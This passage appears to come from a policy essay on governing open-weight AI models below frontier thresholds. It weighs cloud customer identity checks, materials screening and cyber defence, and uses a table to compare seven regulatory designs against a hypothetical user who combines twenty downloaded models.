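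Cloud companies could instead check who their customers are, much as banks do. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required such checks for foreign customers. A customer refused by one company could go to another or split the work among several, unless the companies shared information. A check might deter the user with the twenty models or help the police afterwards, but renting ten chips for a month is too ordinary to raise suspicion.

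Restrictions on materials take effect later and can be more precise. Puri observes that an AI model often needs other inputs or resources to carry out a task. DNA synthesis screening takes advantage of this, but a cyberattack requires little more than a computer and a vulnerable target.

Protection against cyberattacks therefore has to come mainly from defence. Order 14409 already includes some defensive measures. It sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. These measures protect against a group of small models as well as a single large one. Puri adds incident reporting and public education against deception, but notes that both need funding to work at scale.

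Scher and colleagues doubt that defence is enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. In other areas, defenders may win in the end but suffer serious attacks first. For example, all critical computer systems might eventually be secured, but models capable of attacking them could arrive before that work is finished.

Their argument is about superintelligence and is weaker for models four to seven months behind the frontier. That lag may give a large software company enough time to make its repairs, but a small hospital with old equipment may need years.

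This approach places little burden on open research, because developers can keep releasing models without new duties. Small firms that rent chips would have to prove their identity. Most of the cost would fall on cloud companies, DNA suppliers and public budgets, and hospitals and utilities would need much of that public money.

### The twenty models under all seven designs

The table assumes that the user downloaded the twenty models before any new rule began, except where it says otherwise.

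| Design | What triggers it | Who measures | Effect on the user with twenty models | Cost to small firms and open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inference compute | Computing used to run models | Model providers, or users who run their own | None, unless the limit also covers ordinary chatbots | Low for customers of large providers, higher for those running their own models |
| Moving threshold | A share of the largest training run | Developers | None | Very low |
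| Capability threshold | A high score in a screening test | Developers or a public institute | None; new models could each pass alone | Low if the public pays for screening |
| Agency designation | An official's decision | The NSA in the US | None | Low while voluntary, but hard to predict |
| Testing with tools and partners | A separate rule, such as a screening score | Developers, auditors or a public institute | None directly, but tests of similar groups could warn defenders | High if each developer must pay |
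| Very low training limits | Training above 10^24, or more than 16 H100s together | International inspectors | None; an earlier treaty would have prevented the models | Very high |
| Exempt models with other controls | Renting chips, ordering materials or attacking a protected system | Cloud companies, suppliers and defenders | An identity check, and obstacles to some kinds of harm | Low |

The rules for developers do not directly affect this user because they depend on someone acting before a model is released. For models already in circulation, the remaining places to intervene are the user's hardware, materials and targets.

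A public institute could screen each future open-weight model before release by testing it with a standard scaffold and a few partner models. This would cost much less than a full assessment. It would miss some dangerous combinations of models, but it would examine the releases that can't be withdrawn later. Developers would need to be legally required to submit their models, and Trump's order can't require this because it makes participation voluntary.
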